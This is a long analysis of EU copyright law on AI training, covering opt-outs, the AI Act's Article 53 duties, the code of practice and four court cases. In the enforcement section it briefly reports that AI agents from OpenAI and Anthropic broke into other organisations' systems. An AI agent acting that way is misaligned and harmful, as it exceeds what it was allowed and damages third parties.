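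I don't think this history matters much for coverage, however, since legislators often write rules for techniques they cannot foresee, and recital 3 calls for "future-proof" legislation. It matters more for payment, because the legislators ruled out compensation on the expectation of minimal harm, before anyone could buy software that writes articles.

### The three-step test

Article 7(2) makes both exceptions subject to the three-step test, a rule from international copyright treaties. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) takes the order of the steps from a World Trade Organization case about an American law that let many businesses play broadcast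 music without paying. The WTO panel found part of that law too broad to pass the first step because it covered most bars and restaurants.

IPKat concludes that no exception could cover all AI training and still pass. Article 4 looks broad because anyone may use it for any commercial purpose, but it covers only one kind of activity, and only works that are lawfully accessible and whose owners have not opted out.

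The second step is harder for developers. Normal exploitation means the ways rightholders ordinarily earn money from a work. Hardly anyone sold training licences in 2019, but some publishers do now, and free copying could replace those sales. Rightholders can't win just by pointing to the lost fee, because any unpaid use could have been licensed for a fee if the law had forbidden it. Developers can also answer that a publisher who wants to sell licences only has to opt out, but that argument depends on how well the opt-out works.

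At the third step, payment to rightholders can affect whether an exception passes. EU law lets member states allow private copying, for example, only if rightholders receive fair compensation, which many countries collect through a levy on devices. Article 4 provides no compensation, so the opt-out is again rightholders' only protection. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that the exception is incompatible with the test for generative uses. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues instead that courts must assess each case individually. Under that approach, a translation model might pass and an image generator that imitates living illustrators might fail, but developers would not know in advance whether their own model would pass.

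Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, addressed the test in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, he finds that the test does not change the interpretation of the exception he reaches from its wording, context and purpose. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical in that case and advises the Court not to answer them. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had yet to rule, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026). In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that the opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, and that no competition authority has found that they can.

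### Information or expression

Critics also object that a language model takes in protected expression and does not merely extract information. A conventional mining program might search 100,000 medical articles for drugs and side effects that appear together, then produce a list of pairs, after which the articles' wording no longer matters. A language model learns from the wording itself, because training adjusts it to predict the exact next word in the text.

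The description is accurate, but the conclusion only partly follows from it. Grammar, idiom and style are also patterns in text, and copyright doesn't protect them. If the finished model contains only such patterns, the exact words were a means of finding them, as in other text and data mining.

A model that has memorised a song lyric and can recite it arguably still contains a copy, and Article 4 allows copies to be kept only as long as the mining requires. Running a chatbot for paying customers is hard to describe as mining. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* treats such recitation as an unintended error that could count as "incidental inclusion", but that is a separate exception in the 2001 directive, which member states may choose whether to adopt.

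The wording of Article 4 probably covers building a dataset and training on it, but probably not works that the finished model can reproduce. Most of the governments that answered Hungary's questionnaire in 2024 took a narrower view of the exception. If the Court follows Szpunar and leaves the questions on training unanswered, legislators may have to answer them.

### How a rightholder opts out

To opt out under Article 4(3), a rightholder must expressly reserve the use of a work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a piece on the practicalities of opting out, lists terms the article leaves undefined, including "expressly", "appropriate" and "machine-readable". For works that are not online, recital 18 also allows a contract or a unilateral declaration, which could be a line at the front of a printed book.

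The most common opt-out tool online is robots.txt, a small text file on a website that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. A newspaper can exclude OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from its whole site with two lines. But it has to know the name of each crawler it wants to exclude, or else exclude all crawlers and disappear from search engines. The file is also only a request, which a crawler can technically ignore. The European Parliament sees evidence that AI providers have disregarded opt-outs, and eight governments quoted that passage in their May paper for the Council of the EU.

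Metadata is information attached to a page or file. Under the TDM Reservation Protocol, for example, a publisher can mark a page as reserved and link to its licence terms. Photographers can write a reservation into the image file using a format from the press standards body IPTC. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise this format. The reservation stays with the photograph unless someone takes a screenshot of it or uploads it to a platform that removes metadata.

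A website's terms and conditions can reserve rights in ordinary language. Recital 18 lists such terms among machine-readable means, which is odd, because a simple crawler cannot interpret a legal paragraph. Today's language models can, but running one on the terms of every site would add cost, and courts have had to consider how much effort the law requires of developers.

### One article on five websites

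Suppose a newspaper whose robots.txt file excludes every known AI crawler publishes an investigation. A month later, a partner newspaper has paid to reprint it, an advertising site has copied it without permission, a public web archive has stored it, and a reader has pasted four paragraphs into a forum. None of these sites excludes AI crawlers.

A developer sends out a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file it finds. It skips the newspaper's site but collects the other four copies of the investigation. The developer's software removes the duplicates and keeps one full version, so the investigation still ends up in the dataset.

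The newspaper can argue that Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of "works", so its opt-out should apply to every copy of the news article. The developer can reply that a notice on one website is not an appropriate way to reserve the use of a copy on another. The Commission leaves the scope of reservations to the Court of Justice. In the meantime, the newspaper can require its partner to display the same opt-out, but that doesn't cover the other copies.

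If the advertising site's copy is not "lawfully accessible", the exception does not apply, even if nobody has opted out. Recital 18 treats works made available to the public online as lawfully accessible, but it does not specify who must have put them there. The developer usually can't tell from the page whether the site had permission, and the newspaper can't tell which copy the developer used.

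The archive may also have copied the investigation before the newspaper opted out, in which case its copy does not include the opt-out. A developer who downloads the archive years later makes a new copy and is unlikely to notice that the newspaper has since opted out.

A registry could catch some of these copies. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* explains how one would work with fingerprinting, in which software computes a short code from the content itself. The newspaper computes its article's code and records it in the registry with an opt-out. The developer computes codes for the texts it has collected, checks them against the registry and removes the matches. Minor edits and format changes do not prevent a match, so this would probably find the reprint, the advertising site's copy and the archived version. It might miss the forum excerpt and would probably miss a rewritten article.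 The developer also has to obtain a text to compute its code, so it has already made a copy by the time it checks the registry.

### The Commission's search for common signals

The Commission has been working on a list of opt-out protocols that AI providers should respect and on a possible registry. Providers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have already promised to follow robots.txt and other protocols that come out of the Commission's process.

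A consultation on the planned list of opt-out protocols ran until 23 January 2026, after an extension announced by OPI, Greece's copyright organisation. It evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*. Picture agencies want signals inside the file because their photographs circulate online. Project DISCO, a technology industry publication, favours robots.txt and international standards, which suit companies that crawl billions of pages. The parties met again at a workshop on 2 June, and CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) described the discussion as continuing. The Commission plans to review the list at least every two years once it exists, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

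The registry is at the feasibility-study stage. The study found current opt-out mechanisms "in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the study considers a registry feasible and proposes a pilot, with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that handle registrations. STM, which represents scientific publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would not ensure that AI companies comply. A registry would make it harder for developers to miss an opt-out through carelessness, but would do little to stop them from deliberately ignoring it.

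The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs, supports this work with research and technical help. Its 2025 study on generative AI supplied the opt-out techniques for the consultation. CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs* notes that the study also recommended linked databases of opt-outs. EUIPO opened a Copyright Knowledge Centre in November 2025, and Temmink's (2025) presentation on the office's plans listed technical support for combining opt-out information among its tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI providers, so EUIPO can make opting out easier but cannot punish a company that ignores an opt-out.

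### Clarify, ask first or pay

One remedy is to clarify the exception. Parliament, for example, has called for an additional legal framework on licensing for generative AI. Confirming that Article 4 covers generative training would give developers certainty and leave authors with the present opt-out, while excluding such training would require developers to get permission again.

Replacing the opt-out with a consent requirement would stop developers from using the work of people who take no action. If 900 out of 1,000 photographers do nothing, a developer may now use the work of all 900, but could use none of it under a consent rule. One government suggested "opt-in mechanisms for AI use of content" in its reply to the Danish presidency, according to the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). British experience supports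 the case for consent. The UK government favoured an exception with an opt-out in 2024, but shelved the plan after respondents objected that individual creators could not manage opt-outs across many platforms and copies.

If AI developers needed consent, they would lose much of the web, because most owners of small websites would never answer a request. Large companies could still buy big archives. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without solving the problems of consent or of how to share out the money.

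Legislators could instead keep the exception and add payment, which is the option closest to the remuneration right in the appeal of 3 December. If they also kept the opt-out, a photographer could accept the standard fee, or opt out and try to sell her own licence. Payment would also help where the opt-out fails, since the newspaper whose investigation reached a dataset through a reprint would at least have a claim to money. Legislators would have to abandon recital 17's position on compensation and decide whether a rightholder whose work was copied despite an opt-out gets the standard fee or can still sue.

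## The AI Act's copyright duties for model providers

Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models if they have no policy for respecting opt-outs or publish no summary of their training material. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

### Two duties in Article 53

The first paragraph of *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the law, sets out the two duties. Point (c) requires providers to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

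Point (c) mostly concerns how a developer organises itself. If a crawler obeys opt-outs on a million websites but misses one because of a software fault, that site's owner may have a copyright claim, but the developer probably still has the policy that the Act requires. Article 53 does not require the developer to publish the policy.

Both duties fall on the model's provider. An organisation that only scrapes websites or compiles datasets is not a model provider, as Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank supported by Meta and Google. It therefore has neither duty, even if it copies protected works on a huge scale. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of Article 53's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

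The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must publish the summary by the time it puts a new model on the EU market, and must update it at least every six months if it keeps training the model on new data that changes the summary. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. They may omit information from those summaries that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they explain why. A rightholder who suspects that a developer used her work in 2022 may therefore have to wait until August 2027 for a summary, which may not include the information she needs.

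The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the AI omnibus, did not change either duty. The Commission's online text marks every passage that the omnibus changed, and Article 53 has no marks. The omnibus has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

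### What the training summary discloses

The European Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the duty took effect. A provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of training data in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The provider then describes its sources, in more or less detail depending on where the data came from.

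| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training | Names of smaller datasets |
| Works licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for text, images, audio or video | Names of licensors, titles and prices |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names not publicly known |
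| Its own web crawling | Names and behaviour of crawlers, months of collection, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used such data, and from which kinds of service | Individual users' contributions |
| Synthetic data (output of other AI models) | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise a description | The generated material itself |

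A last part covers how the provider respected opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content.

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot on a public snapshot of the web, a picture agency's licensed archive and two million domains that the developer crawled itself. An illustrator shows her drawings on a large portfolio platform and on her own small website. The developer's summary names the web snapshot and links to it, and discloses that the developer has licences for images without naming the agency. It also lists 200,000 of the crawled domains, including the portfolio platform. The illustrator's website is probably among the other 1.8 million, which the developer may leave out.

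She now knows that the developer took something from the platform, but not whether it took her drawings. Sources are listed in the template by domain name ("example.com"), so one entry can cover the pages of every artist on the platform. The web snapshot might also contain her site. Even if she finds it there, the developer may have used only part of the snapshot, and it only has to describe in general terms how it selected that part.

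The Commission recommends that providers answer rightholders who ask whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list. An answer would help the illustrator who has her own website, but providers don't have to give one. The disclosure requirement is lower for small companies, which need to list only 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission justifies these limits by noting that the Act requires a summary. Under Recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The Commission concludes that a list of individual works would go beyond what Article 53 requires. This is a fair reading of the text, and it means the Commission could not require such a list just by revising the template.

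The reasoning on licensed data is weaker. The template requires little information about this data on the grounds that the rightholders are parties to the contracts and so already know about them. A picture agency knows about the contract it signed, but a photographer whose pictures are in its archive may never have seen it.

The summary also leaves out material that a chatbot looks up on the web while answering a question, unless the model learns from it. The Commission acknowledges that such material can significantly influence the output, but makes disclosure optional. On this point, the template is of little help to news publishers, whose articles chatbots retrieve and summarise.

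The summary may be the best way for outsiders to check whether a developer respected an opt-out. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar, the Court of Justice's adviser in the Gemini case, refers rightholders to it for this purpose. A national newspaper can look for its domain in the list and compare the months of crawling with the date it opted out. If the crawling began after that date, the newspaper has good reason to ask questions. If the crawling began earlier and continued past that date, the newspaper can't tell whether the developer copied its articles before or after the opt-out. A small local paper is unlikely to be on the list.

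### The copyright chapter of the code of practice

The requirement to have "a policy to comply" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Companies can follow the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. Its copyright chapter, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has five measures.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to write their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make named parts of the organisation responsible for it. The code only encourages them to publish a summary of the policy.

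Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, signatories promise that their crawlers will not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and will skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent commercial infringers at the time of crawling. The promise to skip infringing sites would not cover a pirate library that no authority has yet identified. According to KIberblick, Szpunar's standard is stricter because he would rule out obviously illegal sources, including pirate sites and shadow libraries, which offer books and articles without permission.

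Under measure 1.3, signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and offer rightholders a way to get automatic notice of changes, such as a web feed. Both help newspapers that exclude crawlers by name. If a signatory also runs a search engine, the code encourages but does not require it to make sure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a site's place in the search results. This may be the most valuable provision in the chapter for publishers that depend on search traffic.

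The measure applies to crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. It leaves open what a signatory must do about opt-outs in a dataset that someone else collected, although the chapter makes clear that copyright law still applies to such material. Since an independent compiler has no duty under Article 53, an opt-out can be missed without either company breaking this promise.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. A developer could, for example, run a filter that compares an answer with known song lyrics before the user sees it. The measure also covers models that a signatory supplies to other companies. Developers of openly released models can warn in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, instead of banning them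 in the terms, but must still build in the technical safeguards.

Measure 1.5 of the code requires each signatory to name a contact point for complaints from rightholders and from collecting societies acting for their members. Complaints can only be about breaches of the chapter's commitments. Signatories must handle sufficiently precise complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the code sets no fixed deadline and does not provide for compensation.

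According to the chapter's introductory paragraphs, following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A court can still find that a signatory's training infringed copyright, even if the signatory has kept every promise in the code.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the code's copyright promises. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

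Meta refused to sign the EU Commission's AI code. It thought the code would slow innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong course on AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google also had concerns about innovation but signed.

Meta, xAI and the others still have to fulfil Article 53. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could mean a policy much like the code's or one that the company thinks works equally well. When the first signatures came in, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign therefore gives up some legal certainty. In practice, rightholders also cannot hold Meta to a complaints procedure that it never promised.

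### Recital 106 and training outside the EU

Copyright law applies country by country, and many of the largest models come from companies outside the EU. To address this, Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any provider that puts a model on the EU market should have the copyright policy, wherever the training took place. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the purpose is to keep companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

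But only a recital covers training abroad, and a recital has less legal force than an article. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that Article 53 itself does not mention training abroad. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article.

Suppose a newspaper has opted out, but an American company copies its articles onto servers in California and trains a model there, and American law allows this. On the usual territorial view, the copying does not break European copyright law either. But when the company starts selling the model in Germany, the Commission could object that the company's policy ignores opt-outs. Quintais asks whether a provider that trained a model lawfully under different rules elsewhere can release it in the EU at all. He thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and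 AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

The company has a good textual argument. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and if that law does not govern copying in California, the company has nothing to comply with there. But the same sentence requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs, and the newspaper's opt-out exists regardless of where the crawler's servers are. If Article 53 did not cover training abroad, it would not apply to many of the models that Europeans use. The wording is probably open enough for a court to rely on the recital to choose between the two readings, though the outcome is far from certain.

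The Court is unlikely to answer this question soon. Szpunar discusses whether EU law can protect works against training abroad, but he does so under the questions he advises the judges not to answer. The dispute matters less for signatories of the code, because measure 1.3 applies to their crawlers wherever the crawlers run.

The duty to publish a summary of training data raises less of a problem when a model is trained outside the EU. Recital 106 concerns only the copyright policy, but publishing the summary is a condition for selling a model in the EU and does not make any copying abroad unlawful. A company that trains its model in California can publish the summary without changing how it trains.

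Even if recital 106 holds, it does not extend copyright itself, so the newspaper would still have no European copyright claim for copying done in California. A new law that requires payment for copying works in training would have the same limit, unless it makes payment a condition of selling the model in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The two duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

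Providers that breach these duties, for example by not publishing the summary, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with all three of its chapters in another way. One of those chapters covers copyright, so copyright is at least within the scope of the Office's checks.

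No fine or formal investigation over the two copyright duties has become public, and the known disputes concern other matters. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as listing security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention copyright.

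Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the AI Office has other urgent work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Rightholders can report problems through the Office's complaint tool, which OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, describes as available to individuals and legal entities. But they cannot ask the Office to find out whether a developer used a particular book. The Office checks whether the provider has a policy and a proper summary, and under recital 108 it does not go through the training data work by work.

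### What the Act leaves to copyright law

Article 53 does not provide for payment, so a developer could fully meet its duties on opt-outs, summaries and complaints without owing authors any money. A fine for breaching the article would not go to rightholders either. More enforcement of the AI Act would therefore not directly meet the November note's central demand, although publishers would find it easier to sell licences if developers respected their opt-outs.

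The Act also gives rightholders no claim of their own. The Commission's notice refers them to mediation and to national courts, and mentions Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article lets judges order disclosure of certain information about an infringement, but only in proceedings already under way. The illustrator would need some evidence to start her lawsuit, but that evidence is in the developer's files.

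The reply to these criticisms is that the legislators deliberately left copyright to copyright law. Quintais describes the AI Act as public law modelled on product safety, under which an authority enforces duties imposed on companies in the public interest. Copyright gives private persons rights that they enforce themselves. Under recital 108, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules, and under recital 109, compliance with the Act does not override those rules. There is also a practical case for this division, because the AI Office would otherwise have to decide who owns millions of works and which exceptions apply to them, and those are questions for courts.

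Project DISCO, the technology industry publication, adds that the EU should enforce the copyright directive and the AI Act effectively before it adds new restrictions. This argument has some force on transparency, because the summaries for older models are not due until August 2027 and nobody can yet judge how useful the full set will be. It is much less convincing on payment, because neither law contains a right to payment and enforcement cannot create one. Quintais doubts that restrictive copyright rules alone would resolve the concern about fair pay for creators.

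The division of labour between the AI Act and copyright law explains why the AI Act contains no right to payment and why amending Article 53 would be an awkward way to create one. But it only partly answers the fifteen states, because they asked for a proposal to strengthen copyright, which is where the legislators of 2024 said the matter belonged.

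## Four court cases on AI training and copied works

The AI Act leaves copyright claims to the courts, so authors and publishers have had to sue to find out how far existing law protects them. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two American AI companies in Munich. A photographer sued the compiler of a dataset in Hamburg, and a Hungarian publisher's case against Google has reached the Court of Justice. None of the four cases has ended in a final judgment.

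### Song lyrics inside a language model: GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs include "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. ChatGPT's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models returned large parts of the lyrics word for word when users typed simple requests for them.

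OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users are responsible for the output they request, and that the text-and-data-mining exception covers any copying in training. The judges therefore had to decide whether a model's billions of numbers can contain a copy of a lyric when no single number stands for a word of it, and whether the exception would cover such a copy.

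On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA on both points. The judges found it irrelevant that the model holds a lyric only as probabilities, because copyright covers reproduction in any form and a simple request could bring the lyric back. An MP3 file similarly contains only numbers, from which software rebuilds the song. But nobody can recover most training works from a language model, so the judgment concerns nine lyrics and not everything in OpenAI's dataset.

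The court held that the exception covered the copies made to build the dataset, but not the training of the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The judges reasoned that mining extracts information from works without affecting the authors' commercial interests, whereas a model that retains a lyric and can deliver it to anyone does affect them. They also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because that would have left the authors without protection.

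The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English: OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and had designed and trained the models, and the prompts were simple. It might be harder to hold OpenAI responsible if a user extracted a lyric with a long prompt that already contained half of it.

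The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The order bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The judges could have asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the exception but saw no need to, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025).

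### Generated music: GEMA v Suno

Suno, an American company, sells a service that turns a short description into a finished song. GEMA sued it in January 2025. Both sides agreed that Suno had trained its model on six famous works. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* lists "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" among them. Suno obtained the recordings by stream-ripping, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, which means it used software to save as files streams that were offered only for playback.

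The same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno on 31 July 2026. It again treated memorised works as copies inside the model, and held that Suno infringed the right of making works available to the public by giving users the songs as output. Suno must stop using the works without consent. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reports that Suno must also disclose its revenues from the works and pay damages, though the court has yet to set the amount. The judgment is not yet final, according to CMS.

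Suno had trained its model in the United States, and the OpenAI judgment had not resolved whether a German court has jurisdiction over training abroad. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the court accepted jurisdiction because the claimant was a collecting society and the claim had a link to a German case. Other rightholders cannot rely on this basis, so the songwriter Kristina Bach, for example, could not have brought the same claim in Munich by herself.

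Jurisdiction only determines which court hears the claim. A German court can hear a case about a car accident in Spain and decide it under Spanish law. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* describes the Suno judgment as finding that the training breached US law and that the storage and reproduction of the songs in Europe breached German law. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, also reads the judgment as applying US law to the US training, according to Cornelißen.

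Reed Smith calls the Munich ruling the first major European decision that training outside the EU can infringe copyright. That is a fair description, but if GEMA's account is right, the judges decided what American law allows rather than applying German copyright in California. American judges need not agree with them. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted fair use as a defence for AI developers who had trained on books, although one warned that developers would often lose if authors brought better evidence of harm to their market.

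### A photograph in a dataset: Kneschke v LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association that compiles open datasets for AI training. Its dataset contains over 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The published dataset links to the pictures and does not include them, but LAION had to download each picture to check that it matched its description. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from the website of a stock photo agency.

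LAION relied on both the research and the general mining exceptions. Kneschke pointed to a clause in the agency's terms of service that prohibited using "automated programs" for scraping or downloading. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* adds that the website's source code contained the same prohibition in ordinary language. The research exception has no opt-out, so the clause could help Kneschke only if LAION did not qualify for that exception.

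The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the photographer Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research. It also commented on the opt-out, although it did not need to. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* reports that the judges thought a licensee such as his agency can declare an opt-out and the photographer can rely on it. This would help photographers, who rarely control the websites that show their work. The judges also suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, but a lawyer quoted by Law360 stresses that this was not part of the judgment.

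Kneschke lost again on 10 December 2025. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg found that LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association doing AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* The court also found that the general exception applied because the agency's clause was not machine-readable. *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, calls this the first substantive ruling on what "machine-readable" means for AI.

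"Machine-readable" can mean that software can load the text, which is true of any web page, or that software can tell from the text that it must not mine the page. The Hamburg appeal judges required more than loadable text. Their approach spares developers from interpreting millions of legal pages, but a photographer's plain refusal in German or English may have no effect. Few crawlers could interpret a legal sentence in 2021, the year of the download, so another court could accept the Hamburg outcome and still decide that the same clause binds a crawler today.

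A commercial developer that uses LAION's dataset has to download the pictures itself, because the dataset contains only links. It cannot use the research exception for those downloads, so it must respect valid opt-outs, even though LAION did not have to under the ruling on research.

Kneschke's case is now pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The Hamburg judges had allowed a further appeal, as Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* notes.

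### News in a chatbot's answers: Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals and earns money from the advertising on them. In July 2023 its site about Lake Balaton published an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary. The answer described a special pool, measuring 25 by 15 metres with a depth of 5 metres, and put its volume at 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. (A full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

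Like Company claims that Google infringed its rights repeatedly between June 2023 and May 2024 by training on its articles and reusing them in answers. It relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in the articles. This separate right, in the 2019 copyright directive, covers the online use of press publications by internet services.

The Budapest Regional Court paused the case and put four questions to the Court of Justice. It asked whether training reproduces press articles and whether the mining exception permits this. It also asked whether the chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public, and whether Google is responsible if they do.

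Advocate General Szpunar thinks the Court should not answer the training questions, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thinks training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher's right would not cover it anyway. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he adds for completeness that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

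Szpunar's advice is more definite on answers that draw on a retrieved article. Publishers do not own the facts in their articles, so he would find a relevant reproduction only if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If such wording appears systematically in answers about the article, Google would usually also be making it available to the public.

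The dolphin summary probably fails this test, Rijo reports, because much of its content did not come from the article. An accurate retelling that follows the article closely would be riskier for Google than an inaccurate one, because the law protects expression, not accuracy. Paraphrasing alone would not put an answer outside the publisher's right. But *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, argues that paraphrased summaries fall outside the right if they stay within "very short extracts".

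Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers consent to chatbot use by leaving their articles open. One of his reasons, which Schrepel highlights, is that the same bots fetch pages for Google's chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. Yet Szpunar later says publishers are in a "strong bargaining position". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point, because a small site that depends on Google for its readers can hardly threaten to withdraw its articles.

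The judges are still deliberating and have set no date for a judgment. Once they rule, the Budapest court will apply their interpretation to the facts of the case. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* describes those facts as unclear.

### Proving that a developer used a work

In the OpenAI case, GEMA could show the court lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and in the Suno case it could point to an undisputed training set. Kneschke could look for his photograph in a public dataset. Like Company had no such evidence of training, so the whole EU may have to wait for an answer to the two training questions.

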